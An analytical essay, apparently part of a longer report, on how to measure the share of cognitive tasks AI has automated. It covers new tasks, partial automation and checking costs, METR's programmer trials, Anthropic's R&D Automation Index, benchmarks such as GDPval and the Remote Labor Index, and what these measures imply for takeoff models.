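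Autor and colleagues estimated the effect of new patents on employment using variation in patenting that came from breakthroughs two decades earlier. They estimate that between 1980 and 2018, 10% more augmenting patents raised employment in the affected jobs by about 0.3% a decade, while 10% more automating patents lowered it by about 0.5%. For 1940 to 1980, the gain was about 0.5% and the loss about 0.3%, though the loss was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This suggests that the balance has moved towards automation, but they consider their measures too new to settle the question.

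These results count against the common claim that automating a job creates new work in its place, but they don't refute Acemoglu and Restrepo's mechanism. Autor and colleagues compared occupations within the same decade, so they couldn't detect whether cheaper labour encourages new tasks across the whole economy.

### Whether AI would do the new tasks too

Some people infer from history that new tasks for humans will always keep the share of cognitive tasks automated below 100%. *GATE* mentions commentators who expect such tasks to prevent both full automation and mass unemployment.

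A little new human work is enough to keep the automated share below 100%. If AI does everything on the old list, and new human tasks pay 5% as much in total as the old list did, the automated share of the updated list is 1 ÷ 1.05, or about 95%. For people to keep half the work, weighted by wages, the new tasks would have to pay as much as the entire old list did. The historical argument is much more plausible as a defence of a 95% share than of a 50% share.

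Even the weaker version holds only if new tasks keep appearing and people get some of them because AI can't do them or costs too much. The census index is good evidence that new work kept appearing until 2018, but it is poor evidence about who gets new tasks, because it lists only jobs that people hold. If machines had taken nine out of ten new tasks since 1940, the index would include only the tenth that went to people. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that automation may create new tasks for machines, which they can't measure.

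The usual reply to the historical argument is that AI able to do every existing cognitive task could probably do the new ones too. Earlier machines were narrow. A power loom could weave, but it couldn't do the new railway jobs, so people did them. AI at the 100% mark would have no such gap in its cognitive abilities, at least as measured by existing tasks.

This reply assumes that new cognitive tasks call on much the same abilities as old ones, and that AI can apply its abilities to unfamiliar tasks or learn them quickly. It also assumes that AI is cheap enough to use. The census titles give some support to the first assumption, since many of them describe specialised versions of existing work.

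It is more doubtful that AI at the 100% mark could handle unfamiliar tasks. In his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson says this AI could be one general system or many narrow ones working together, and he thinks the narrow ones fit his model better. A collection of narrow systems could do every task on the 2020 list and still be unable to do one that appeared last month. A general system could probably do the new task, or learn it about as fast as a person.

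Testing AI is new work that AI has created. METR tried to have models design its tests and failed, which suggests that people still have an advantage in this work. But this is one task at one organisation, and AI in 2026 couldn't do every existing cognitive task either. The result shows that AI can create work it can't yet do, which both sides could accept.

How long each new task stays human matters as much as whether AI eventually learns it. If new titles had replaced old ones at a steady pace since 1940, about 1.2% of employment would have moved into new titles each year. Suppose that new tasks arrive at this pace and AI can do all the older ones:

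- If AI takes 30 years to learn each new task, people keep about 30% of tasks.
- If it takes two years, they keep about 2%.
- If it takes two years but new tasks arrive ten times as fast, they keep just over 20%.

This calculation treats job titles as tasks, which probably exaggerates how fast new tasks appear. Even so, it shows that if AI learned quickly, the historical rate of new work would leave people very little to do. People would keep a large share of tasks only if AI created new ones much faster than past technologies did, or was slow to learn them.

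People could also keep tasks that AI does better. Suppose an hour on an AI server produces $1,000 of research or $50 of checking, while an hour of a person's time produces $10 of research or $25 of checking. The server is better at both, but using it for checking wastes $950 an hour, so the person does the checking. This arrangement, an example of comparative advantage, lasts only while servers are scarce. Once there are enough servers to do all the worthwhile research, a firm will hire the person only if two hours of wages cost less than an hour on the server. The share of tasks that AI does could therefore stay below 100% even after the share it can do reaches 100%, but this doesn't guarantee people much work or good pay.

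The historical argument is strongest while AI can do only some existing tasks, because new tasks can appear where people still have an advantage. It is weaker once AI can do all existing tasks, especially if a single general system can do them. People could keep doing new physical tasks for longer. Since 1980, much of the new work for people without college degrees has been in personal and health services, and many of those jobs require someone to be physically present. People may also keep some new jobs because customers want a person to do them.

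### New tasks in Davidson's model and GATE

Davidson uses 2020 weights, so his percentages exclude new tasks, which he concedes is a weakness. However, he describes AI at 100% as able to replace all human cognitive output, which would include tasks that aren't on the 2020 list. When he published the report, his model's median date for AI that could perform every cognitive task was 2043. If new job titles keep appearing at the pace seen in the census, about 24% of employment in 2043 would be in titles that didn't exist in 2020. If AI could do none of that work, an AI that could do everything on the 2020 list could do about 76% of the work in 2043. If new tasks are mostly variations on old ones, the gap would be much smaller.

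New tasks affect the length of a takeoff less when the takeoff is short. At the same pace, only about 3.5% of employment would move into new job titles during a three-year takeoff, although AI might speed this up.

Leaving out new tasks also removes a limit on output. Under Davidson's formula from the first section, if people keep 2% of tasks and everyone moves into them, unlimited AI can multiply output by at most 125,000, which is hardly a limit. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, the limit is about 270. If people have no tasks left, labour doesn't limit output in either case.

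GATE also keeps its set of tasks fixed, so cheap labour can't lead inventors to create new work the way it does in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. Economic incentives can change when AI automates tasks but not their order. Epoch AI acknowledges that new tasks could appear as automation proceeds, and that incentives could influence which tasks inventors automate, but it left these features out because they would make the model harder to compute and because labour markets weren't its main interest.

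GATE offers two settings for workers whose tasks AI takes over. In one they move smoothly into the tasks that AI can't yet do, and in the other they leave the labour force permanently. Neither setting lets them move into work that didn't exist at the start.

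## Tasks that AI does only in part

AI often does some of the work in a task and leaves the rest to a person. In the five-task example, suppose AI writes the first drafts, so a person spends 8 hours on drafting (task B) instead of 20. Drafting earned 20% of all wages before AI arrived, and the person's time on it has fallen by 60%. What drafting adds to the share of tasks automated depends on the scoring rule:

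| Scoring rule | Points that B adds to the share by wages |
|---|---|
| A task counts only if AI completes it from end to end | 0 |
| A task counts for the fraction of human time that AI saves | 12 |
| A task counts in full if AI saves at least half the time | 20 |

These rules resemble the earlier ones for mixed tasks, but they measure the hours people still work rather than which parts of a task AI can do. The 8 hours may include new work, such as instructing the AI and correcting its drafts.

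All three rules can mislead. Counting only end-to-end completion gives AI no credit even if it cuts the person's work from 20 hours to ten minutes. A threshold makes the share jump when the time saved crosses it. If drafting still took 11 hours, the time saved would be 45% instead of 60%, but B would add nothing instead of 20 points. Counting the time saved avoids both problems but gives every hour the same weight. If only an $80-an-hour editor can fix AI's drafts, the 8 hours cost $640, down from the $800 the firm used to pay for drafting. The firm saves 60% of the time but only 20% of the money, so counting the money saved would add 4 points instead of 12.

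### Time saved and tasks taken over

Suppose AI saves people 60% of their time on every task in an economy. An hour's work now takes 24 minutes, so people produce 2.5 times as much. More AI can't raise output further unless it shortens those 24 minutes, because every task still needs a person.

Suppose instead that AI takes over 60% of tasks entirely, all tasks are equally important, and workers move to the other 40%. Each remaining task then gets 2.5 times as much labour. If AI does as much of each of its tasks as people do of each of theirs, output again rises 2.5-fold, but this time more AI labour raises it further. With Davidson's value for the substitution parameter (ρ = −0.5), output is about 7 times the original if AI does ten times as much per task as people do, and about 12 times if it does 100 times as much. By the formula from the first section, the limit is 1/(0.4)³, or about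 16.

The second economy isn't always better off than the first. If the displaced workers couldn't move to other tasks, output wouldn't rise at all if AI did only as much work as they had done, and even unlimited AI labour would raise it at most 6.25-fold. The first economy gets its 2.5-fold gain without anyone changing jobs.

Both economies are 60% automated by the time-saved rule. By the end-to-end rule, the first is 0% automated and the second 60%. By the threshold rule, the first is 100% automated, even though people still work on every task in it. Using the first economy's 60% in a takeoff model as the share of tasks AI has taken over could overestimate that economy's output by a factor of six.

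Partial automation can still transform an economy if the human time each task requires keeps shrinking. Saving 90% of the time on every task multiplies output by 10, and saving 95% multiplies it by 20.

### Checking and reliability

AI saves less time than it seems to when a person has to check its work. Suppose that a person instructs the AI, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the result is no good. The average time is

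time with AI = q + c + (1 − p) × h

where q is the time it takes to give instructions, c is the time it takes to check, p is the chance that AI's work is usable, and h is the time the task takes by hand. The table shows the average time for a one-hour task with five minutes of instructions.

| Chance that AI's work is usable | If checking takes 20 minutes | If checking takes 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
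| 100% | 25 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 90% | 31 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 50% | 55 minutes | 85 minutes |

When checking takes 50 minutes, AI that is right nine times out of ten is slightly worse than no AI. Skipping the check is risky. If each bad result takes ten hours to fix later, a 10% failure rate adds an hour to the average task, which is longer than either kind of check takes.

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use its AI model Claude. In one Index report, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often at tasks that take people longer, so it weighted tasks by success rate as well as importance to estimate how much of each job Claude can do. This is better than ignoring failures, but a success rate doesn't measure time saved. In the table, AI that succeeds half the time saves only 5 minutes in 60, or 8%, when checking takes 20 minutes.

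The effort required also depends on how often work passes between AI and a person. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can have AI do the background research, examples and slides in one go, then check the finished lecture. A tutor needs much the same things, but between exchanges with a student, and so has fewer chances to give AI several steps at once.

Checking can become the main limit on output once AI does most of the rest. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* states that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges. Human code review then became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit the gain from speeding up the others.

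Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the day writing code, 20% reviewing it and 40% on other work. If AI writes all the code instantly, the engineer can do at most about 1.7 times as much work (1/0.6). If AI's code also takes twice as long to review, the figure falls to 1.25. AI would then write 100% of the code but save a fifth of the engineer's time.

### A randomised trial

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. When the programmers could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models from that time.

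Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. By the time-saved rule, AI's contribution to these tasks was negative. The programmers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent some time checking and cleaning up its code. They also knew their projects so well that they were fast without help, which left AI less time to save.

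The trial provides little evidence about programmers on unfamiliar projects or about later AI. METR began a larger experiment later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considered the estimates unreliable because many programmers had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped a lot with those tasks, so the true time savings may have been larger.

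Programmers' beliefs about time saved did not match what happened, which is a reason to doubt surveys on the subject. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of how staff used AI provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

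With a graded scale, raters don't have to call each task either automated or not. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) divides the research and development (R&D) of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rates each from 0 to 5.

| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up or polishing text | Works much as before |
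| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Directs the work and reviews all of it |
| 3 ("collaborates") | Large pieces of the task | Directs AI closely, makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 ("leads") | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 ("autonomous") | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI divided a task further if AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and also notes that automating AI research might not require AI to do every task on the list. For example, human researchers write memos to summarise results for colleagues, but AI systems may communicate with one another in other ways.

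*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses this scale to measure how much of the company's AI R&D Claude does. Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate them. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work (level 4) in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and Claude worked fully autonomously (level 5) in none of the areas measured.

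The same ratings therefore put the share automated at 0%, 26% or over 90%, depending on the level at which work counts as automated. None of these figures is the share of human time saved. Suppose that 26% of the work is at level 4 and 64% at level 3. If AI saves 80% of the time at level 4 and 40% at level 3, it saves about 46% overall. If it saves 50% and 10% instead, it saves about 19%. Averaging the levels wouldn't measure time saved either, because the step from 2 to 3 may not save as much time as the step from 4 to 5.

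Because the percentage depends on a threshold, the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may make progress look more sudden than it was. If much of the work was just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised a lot of it to that level.

The percentage also depends on the total amount of work, which AI can increase. AI makes it cheap to run experiments that nobody would have paid a person to do, and Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Suppose staff still do the same 100 pieces of work, and AI leads another 35 that would not otherwise have happened. AI then leads 35 of 135, or 26%, without having replaced anyone. This is a problem if the index weights work by volume. Weighting each piece by its value would reduce the problem, but it is easier to tell from work records what people and agents did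 than what the work was worth.

It is also hard to know how reliable the ratings are. Distinguishing "close direction" from "a general request" takes judgement, and a model that reads Slack messages has no record of what people decided in conversation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the index.

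METR has already used internal data and staff interviews to examine a related question, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have been surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by helping researchers. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. This fits an index with a lot of work at levels 3 and 4 and none at level 5.

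Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### The last 10% of a job

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". On this view, the remaining tenth of the work expands to fill the working day, and people become far more productive instead of losing their jobs. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans considers this possible but not guaranteed.

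Demand is the most obvious condition. If a lawyer's case took ten hours and now takes one, the lawyer can handle ten times as many cases. For all lawyers to stay fully employed, clients must bring ten times as many. Suppose that AI is free, lawyers' hourly pay doesn't change, and the price of a case falls by 90%. The result depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price:

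- With an elasticity of 0.5, clients bring about 3.2 times as many cases, and the work employs 32% as many lawyers as before.
- With an elasticity of 1, they bring ten times as many, and employment stays the same.
- With an elasticity of 1.5, they bring about 32 times as many, and employment triples.

If the cost of AI kept the price at a fifth of its old level instead of a tenth, the elasticity would have to be about 1.4 to keep employment from falling. This condition is easier to meet for a whole economy than for one occupation, because people who produce ten times as much have more to spend but may not spend it on lawyers.

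Lawyers can also spend more time on the last tenth of each case. Gans suggests that a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could spend more time understanding what the client wants and testing a strategy. If lawyers spent four hours on this work instead of one, clients would need to bring only 2.5 times as many cases to keep every lawyer busy. Clients would also have to value the extra attention enough to pay for it, which is most plausible when the remaining work limits the quality of the whole service, as in the O-ring model Gans developed with Goldfarb.

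The effect on pay depends on which tasks remain. Drawing on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, Gans gives the example of an accounting clerk whose software takes over routine bookkeeping. The clerk still deals with exceptions and clients, which fewer people can do, so wages may rise while employment falls. If software took over the most expert tasks instead, more people could do the job, and employment might rise while wages fell.

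When AI does nine tenths of a job, the remaining tenth doesn't have to stay with the person who does it now. A firm could give what remains of ten such jobs to one specialist. Gans describes a radiologist who interprets images and consults with other doctors, while someone else checks the quality of the hospital's AI. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could combine consultation and quality control in one job or keep them separate.

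Finally, AI must remain unable to do the last tenth, or at least not worth using for it. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), gives a reason why better tools might make firms less inclined to automate a task completely. In their model, a worker keeps improving a product until no further opportunity for improvement turns up. If the worker finds another opportunity with probability γ each time, and each improvement is worth M after the cost of the effort, the expected value of the whole process is

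V = γM ÷ (1 − γ)

Suppose a designer has a γ of 0.8 and makes four improvements on average, while a fully automated system has a γ of 0.5 and makes one. If each improvement is worth $100, replacing the designer with the system loses $300 of value on average. If a better design tool does more of the work and raises the value of each improvement to $200 for both the designer and the system, the loss rises to $600, so the designer's judgement becomes more valuable.

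This argument depends on people staying better than AI at spotting opportunities. If AI's γ also rose to 0.8, the designer's advantage would disappear, however good the tool was. The model therefore explains why people might keep part of a task for a long time, but not why they would keep it once AI could perform 100% of cognitive tasks.

If the last tenth of the job expands to fill the day, AI has automated 90% of the job measured by the hours it used to take, but none of it measured by a survey of how workers spend their time now.

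### Partial automation and the length of takeoff

Davidson's Open Philanthropy report argues for a shorter takeoff partly on the grounds that partial automation is difficult. To use AI for half of a job, a firm has to separate that half from the rest, give the AI the information it needs and arrange for someone to check the results, which may not be worth the trouble. AI that can do the whole job requires less reorganization because it can take the worker's place.

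AI would then have to be more capable before it could readily automate 20% of tasks, while the capability needed for 100% would stay about the same. If practical difficulties raised Davidson's figure for the 20% mark from 10^32 FLOP to 10^33, the effective FLOP gap would shrink from four orders of magnitude to three. If effective compute grew at the same rate, takeoff would be about a quarter shorter.

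Anthropic's index is some evidence that the difficulties can be overcome, since most of the company's R&D work already combines people and AI. But an AI company is unusually well placed to rearrange its work around AI, and a tutor or a hospital might find it much harder.

Partial automation could also speed up AI research before takeoff officially begins. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI could accelerate R&D substantially before fully automating it. If people did most tasks with AI's help but AI completed few on its own, the end-to-end rule would still put the economy below 20%, even though effective compute was already growing faster. The time-saved rule would put the start of takeoff earlier but leave its end unchanged, since both rules reach 100% only when people have no work left in any task. A threshold rule could also put the end earlier, because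 it reaches 100% as soon as AI halves the time every task takes.

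## Possible, profitable and actual automation

People who agree on the tasks, the weights and the treatment of partial automation can still mean different things by "automated". They may mean that AI can do a task, that there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it, that replacing them would be profitable, or that firms have already replaced them.

Possible, profitable and actual automation can differ widely, as the five-task example shows. Suppose AI can do record-keeping (A), drafting (B) and analysis (C). Analysis takes so much computing that the world's chips could replace only a few analysts. Automating record-keeping would save money, but connecting AI to the firms' old databases would take two years. Firms could profitably automate drafting within months, and firms that account for half of all drafting have done so.

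| Test | What passes | Share by wages |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the task | A, B and C | 55% |
| There is enough computing to replace everyone who does it | A and B | 35% |
| Firms could switch at a profit within a year | B | 20% |
| Firms have switched | Half of B | 10% |

Each share in this table is smaller than the one above it, but it doesn't have to be. Actual automation can exceed profitable automation if firms use AI at a loss for a while to gain experience or impress investors.

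### "Perform", "automate" and "readily"

Davidson's Open Philanthropy report distinguishes these tests with the words "perform", "automate" and "readily". AI can perform a task if a single running copy can do it. AI can automate the task if there is also enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who does it. AI can readily automate the task if, in addition, organisations would profit from doing the engineering and changing their workflows to use it, and could finish that work within a year if they made it a priority.

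The one-year limit applies to installation, not payback, so a system that takes ten months to install and four years to earn back its cost would still count. A firm that could switch within a year but waits five years doesn't lower the share. In principle, the world could therefore reach both of Davidson's marks, 20% and 100%, before many firms had switched.

Davidson defines the effective FLOP gap by what AI can readily perform and the length of takeoff by what it can readily automate. Switching between these criteria usually changes his results by less than a year, because compute for running AI is seldom scarce in his model. On his best guesses, AI that can do every cognitive task takes 10^36 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP per second to run. If training lasts about four months, or 10^7 seconds, the chips must perform 10^29 FLOP per second. After training, the same chips could run 10^13 copies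 of the AI, which matches Davidson's figure of about ten trillion.

Computing could be much scarcer near the start of takeoff. A training run at the 20% mark is 10,000 times smaller, so the same calculation gives a billion copies if each needs as much computing as before. AI also does better when it can try a problem many times. Davidson cites a result from OpenAI in which generating 100 solutions and picking the best improved performance in mathematics as much as making the model 30 times larger. If AI needed 100 attempts at every task, a billion copies would do the work of ten million, far fewer than a fifth of the world's workers. This is a pessimistic case, since weaker AI probably takes less computing to run and the world has other chips. But it shows how AI could be able to perform 20% of tasks some time before there was enough computing to automate them.

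### Two tests of paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests capability on tasks from 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. OpenAI chose the highest-earning knowledge occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the usual headline figure is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, that share is 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

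The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses 240 projects from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

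GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals on 85% of one set of paid tasks and 6% of another. Both tests count tasks instead of weighting them by wages, and both use a professional's work as the standard, so differences in weighting or standard can't explain most of the gap.

The biggest difference is probably the kind of work. GDPval draws on occupations such as compliance officer, editor and estate agent, where much of the output is written. Freelancers in the RLI make 3D models, floor plans, animations and audio as well as reports and data analysis. Much of this requires professional graphics software, which AI often uses badly. When GPT-5.5 was asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, it produced a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

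A project on the RLI can also fail because its files are incomplete or unusable. When Scale Labs examined early failures, 46% involved poor quality, 36% incomplete work and 18% technical problems such as corrupt or empty files (a project could fail in several ways). A lawyer's memo may still beat another lawyer's despite a weak paragraph, but a client can't use a video that stops halfway.

Project length explains little. RLI projects take longer on average than GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate within the RLI doesn't fall as projects get longer, so it chose not to calculate time horizons of the kind METR uses. AI can fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet it can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

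Neither figure is a share of cognitive tasks. The RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that involves direct contact with clients, physical labour or results that take a long time to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already worked out what the client wants and gathered the files. Brand and Burnham expect progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness, but don't think high scores would mean that AI could take over whole digital professions.

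### Later models and stricter marking

The best RLI score was 2.5% when the test launched, so it rose more than sixfold in under a year. By July 2026 the evaluators had also raised each AI's budget per project from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and allowed up to 24 hours of running time and a second AI to criticise the work before submission. This is a sensible way to find out what AI can do, but it means better models account for only part of the rise.

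GDPval has become less informative for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the September 2026 flagship's results on other professional tests instead of GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of GDPval, rates Astra about 45 Elo points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. These ratings rank models against each other and don't measure the share of tasks on which either model matches a person.

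The marking rule can affect a score as much as the choice of model. On 122 tasks in Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, GPT-6 Astra averages 73.1% but passes only 42.6% of tasks outright. A forecaster could report either number as its performance on professional work. Scores can also differ between versions of the same test. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Astra scores 41.4% in OpenAI's results and 69% in Artificial Analysis's version.

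A model that passes a test once may not pass it next time. On a cybersecurity test called SRE-Bench, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The second figure better measures what AI can do at least once, but a firm benefits from the extra attempts only if it can tell which of the four worked. Checking is often easy in programming, where the code either runs or doesn't, but it takes a lot of work for RLI projects. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%.

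Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a less formal test, in which a staff member gave AI agents three tasks from the job and asked whether the results were good enough to use. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for the GATE model, but the copy's predictions differed widely from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article that still needed a complete rewrite after about forty comments. The agents did worst at copying a finished article to two websites, which takes a person around two hours, and one of them invented the footnotes. The three tasks were chosen to be hard, and the models were from before February 2026. Still, the results suggest why GPT-5.2 could reach parity with experts on GDPval, as Epoch AI notes, while the economy showed little effect.

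AI's capabilities may be improving fairly evenly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. It found mostly broad, continuous improvement, with little sign of AI suddenly mastering a narrow group of tasks. The share of tasks AI does acceptably could still jump if its work on many others is just short of acceptable, as may have happened with Anthropic's index.

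### When automation pays

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) examined which tasks were worth automating with computer vision, AI that interprets images. It concluded that, at the costs of the time, automation would be cheaper than human labor for only about 23% of the work computer vision could do, measured by the wages firms paid for that work.

Whether automating a task is profitable can depend on the size of the firm. Suppose a small workshop spends $6,000 a year on checking parts by eye. A custom vision system costs $50,000 to build and $5,000 a year to run, so it would take 50 years to pay for itself. A factory that spends $120,000 a year on the same checks would recover the cost in about five months. By Davidson's definition, AI can readily perform the task in the factory but not in the workshop. Anyone calculating the share of tasks AI can readily perform must therefore count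 each firm's work separately or choose a rule for tasks that meet the definition in only some firms.

General-purpose models can now interpret images without special training for each job. If the workshop could connect one for $2,000 and run it for $1,000 a year, it too would break even in about five months. The 23% is therefore probably too low today, though cheaper models don't remove the cost of cameras, testing or mistakes. The original estimate doesn't show how much higher the figure should be.

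Computing for office work can be very cheap. Developers pay $50 per million tokens (fragments of words) that GPT-6 Astra generates, and it generated 5.1 million in Snorkel AI's results. If that total covers one attempt at each of the 122 tasks, the cost is about $2 per task and $5 per task passed, excluding input tokens. An hour of a professional's time to check the result would cost many times more.

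Longer projects can be different. A client could try AI first on every RLI project and hire a freelancer only when the AI failed. Projects cost about $633 on average, so the expected saving per project is $633 multiplied by the AI's success rate.

| Model | Success rate | Expected saving per project | Most the AI could spend per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
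| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |

If each model spent its full allowance, only Opus 4.8 would save the client money, and only about $3 before the cost of checking the work. Fable 5, the most capable of the three, would lose the client the most. Models often spend less than the limit, which would raise the saving, but it would be smaller if they tended to succeed on cheap projects. A client who could predict which projects AI would get right could avoid most of the waste. So if AI can do 16% of projects, using it might be profitable for nearly all of those or for none, depending on how well the client can choose.

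Scale Labs reports a measure called cost savings, which counts a failed project as a saving of zero. The saving is actually negative, because the client pays for the failed attempt and then has to pay a freelancer as well.

### Measuring what firms have handed over

Most evidence about AI use counts people or firms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years of it reaching the mass market, faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. Such counts treat someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month the same as someone who uses AI to do half their job.

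Surveys of firms, such as the US Census Bureau's, have the same limitation. Suppose the five-task economy consists of ten equal firms, and two of them use AI for half of their drafting. The adoption rate is 20%. Drafting accounts for 20% of wages, so the share of tasks automated is 20% × 20% × 50%, or 2%. The adoption rate would still be 20% if those two firms automated all their work.

Anthropic's Economic Index gets closer to tasks, because it matches people's conversations with Claude to the tasks in O*NET. However, a task's share of conversations doesn't measure how much of the work AI helps with. If people used Claude twice as much for everything, every task's share would stay the same, even though AI was helping with twice as much work. A task can also appear in the data because a few people tried using Claude for it, while nearly everyone else in the occupation still does it without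 AI.

Records from a single workplace can be more exact. Anthropic, for example, used such records to calculate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, but an AI company isn't a typical employer.

Adoption can also change the work. In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours of work, and clients were combining tasks in new ways. The RLI's projects came from the same market, but a fixed set of old projects doesn't include such changes. For example, a firm that once bought a logo may now want a logo, a website and a system that writes its product descriptions. The study doesn't show that AI made projects grow, since clients with more money may be quicker to ask for AI. OpenAI and Upwork also have a commercial interest in the findings.

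### Davidson's revenue test

All of these figures can be roughly checked against the dollar value of what AI adds to output. Davidson's $10 trillion a year for the 20% mark is equivalent to $0.5 trillion for each 1% of the world's labour. He infers that AI would have to add about $0.5 trillion to output each year to have automated 1% of cognitive tasks. When he wrote his Open Philanthropy report, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, which this conversion equates to 0.02% to 0.2% of the world's labour. He concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

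By the same conversion, AI companies need combined sales of $500 billion a year to reach 1% on revenue alone. Their sales have grown greatly since 2023, and Stanford HAI describes revenue growth at the leading companies in 2025 as historically fast. Private companies' sales figures are usually unaudited, though, and an annualised figure often just multiplies a recent month by twelve. A company that sells $2 billion of AI in its best month can announce $24 billion a year even if it sold only $12 billion over the previous twelve months.

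Revenue can also differ widely from the output that AI adds. If AI did $1,000 of bookkeeping for $50, and AI companies sold all its other work at the same discount, they would reach Davidson's 1% mark with sales of only $25 billion. Revenue can also exceed the added output, as when people buy AI for amusement or for experiments that produce nothing useful. When a firm pays for an app and the app's maker pays for a model, adding up both companies' sales counts some of the money twice.

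Some of generative AI's value does not appear in GDP. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year in consumer surplus from it, meaning value beyond what they paid. That is about a third of Davidson's $0.5 trillion, but much of it comes from things nobody was previously paid to do, so it should not be treated as automated work.

The test's main weakness is that it uses actual sales to judge what AI could readily do. A model released last month may be able to take over a great deal of work but have earned almost nothing. Davidson's conclusion was reasonable for the AI of 2023. For models that can match experts on most GDPval tasks, low revenue is better evidence that firms haven't switched yet than that they couldn't.

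### Present-day figures

The available estimates fit the four tests as follows.

| Test | Estimate | Source and date | What it is a share of, and the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the task | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | OpenAI, 2026 | Tasks from 44 knowledge occupations, by count |
| AI can do the task | 42.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | Snorkel AI, autumn 2026 | 122 professional tasks, by count |
| AI can do the task | 15.8% (Fable 5) | Center for AI Safety, July 2026 | Freelance projects, by count |
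| There is enough computing | No direct measurement | Davidson's model of 2023 assumes it is rarely scarce | All cognitive tasks, by 2020 value |
| Switching pays | About 23% | Svanberg and colleagues, 2024 | Computer-vision tasks, by wages |
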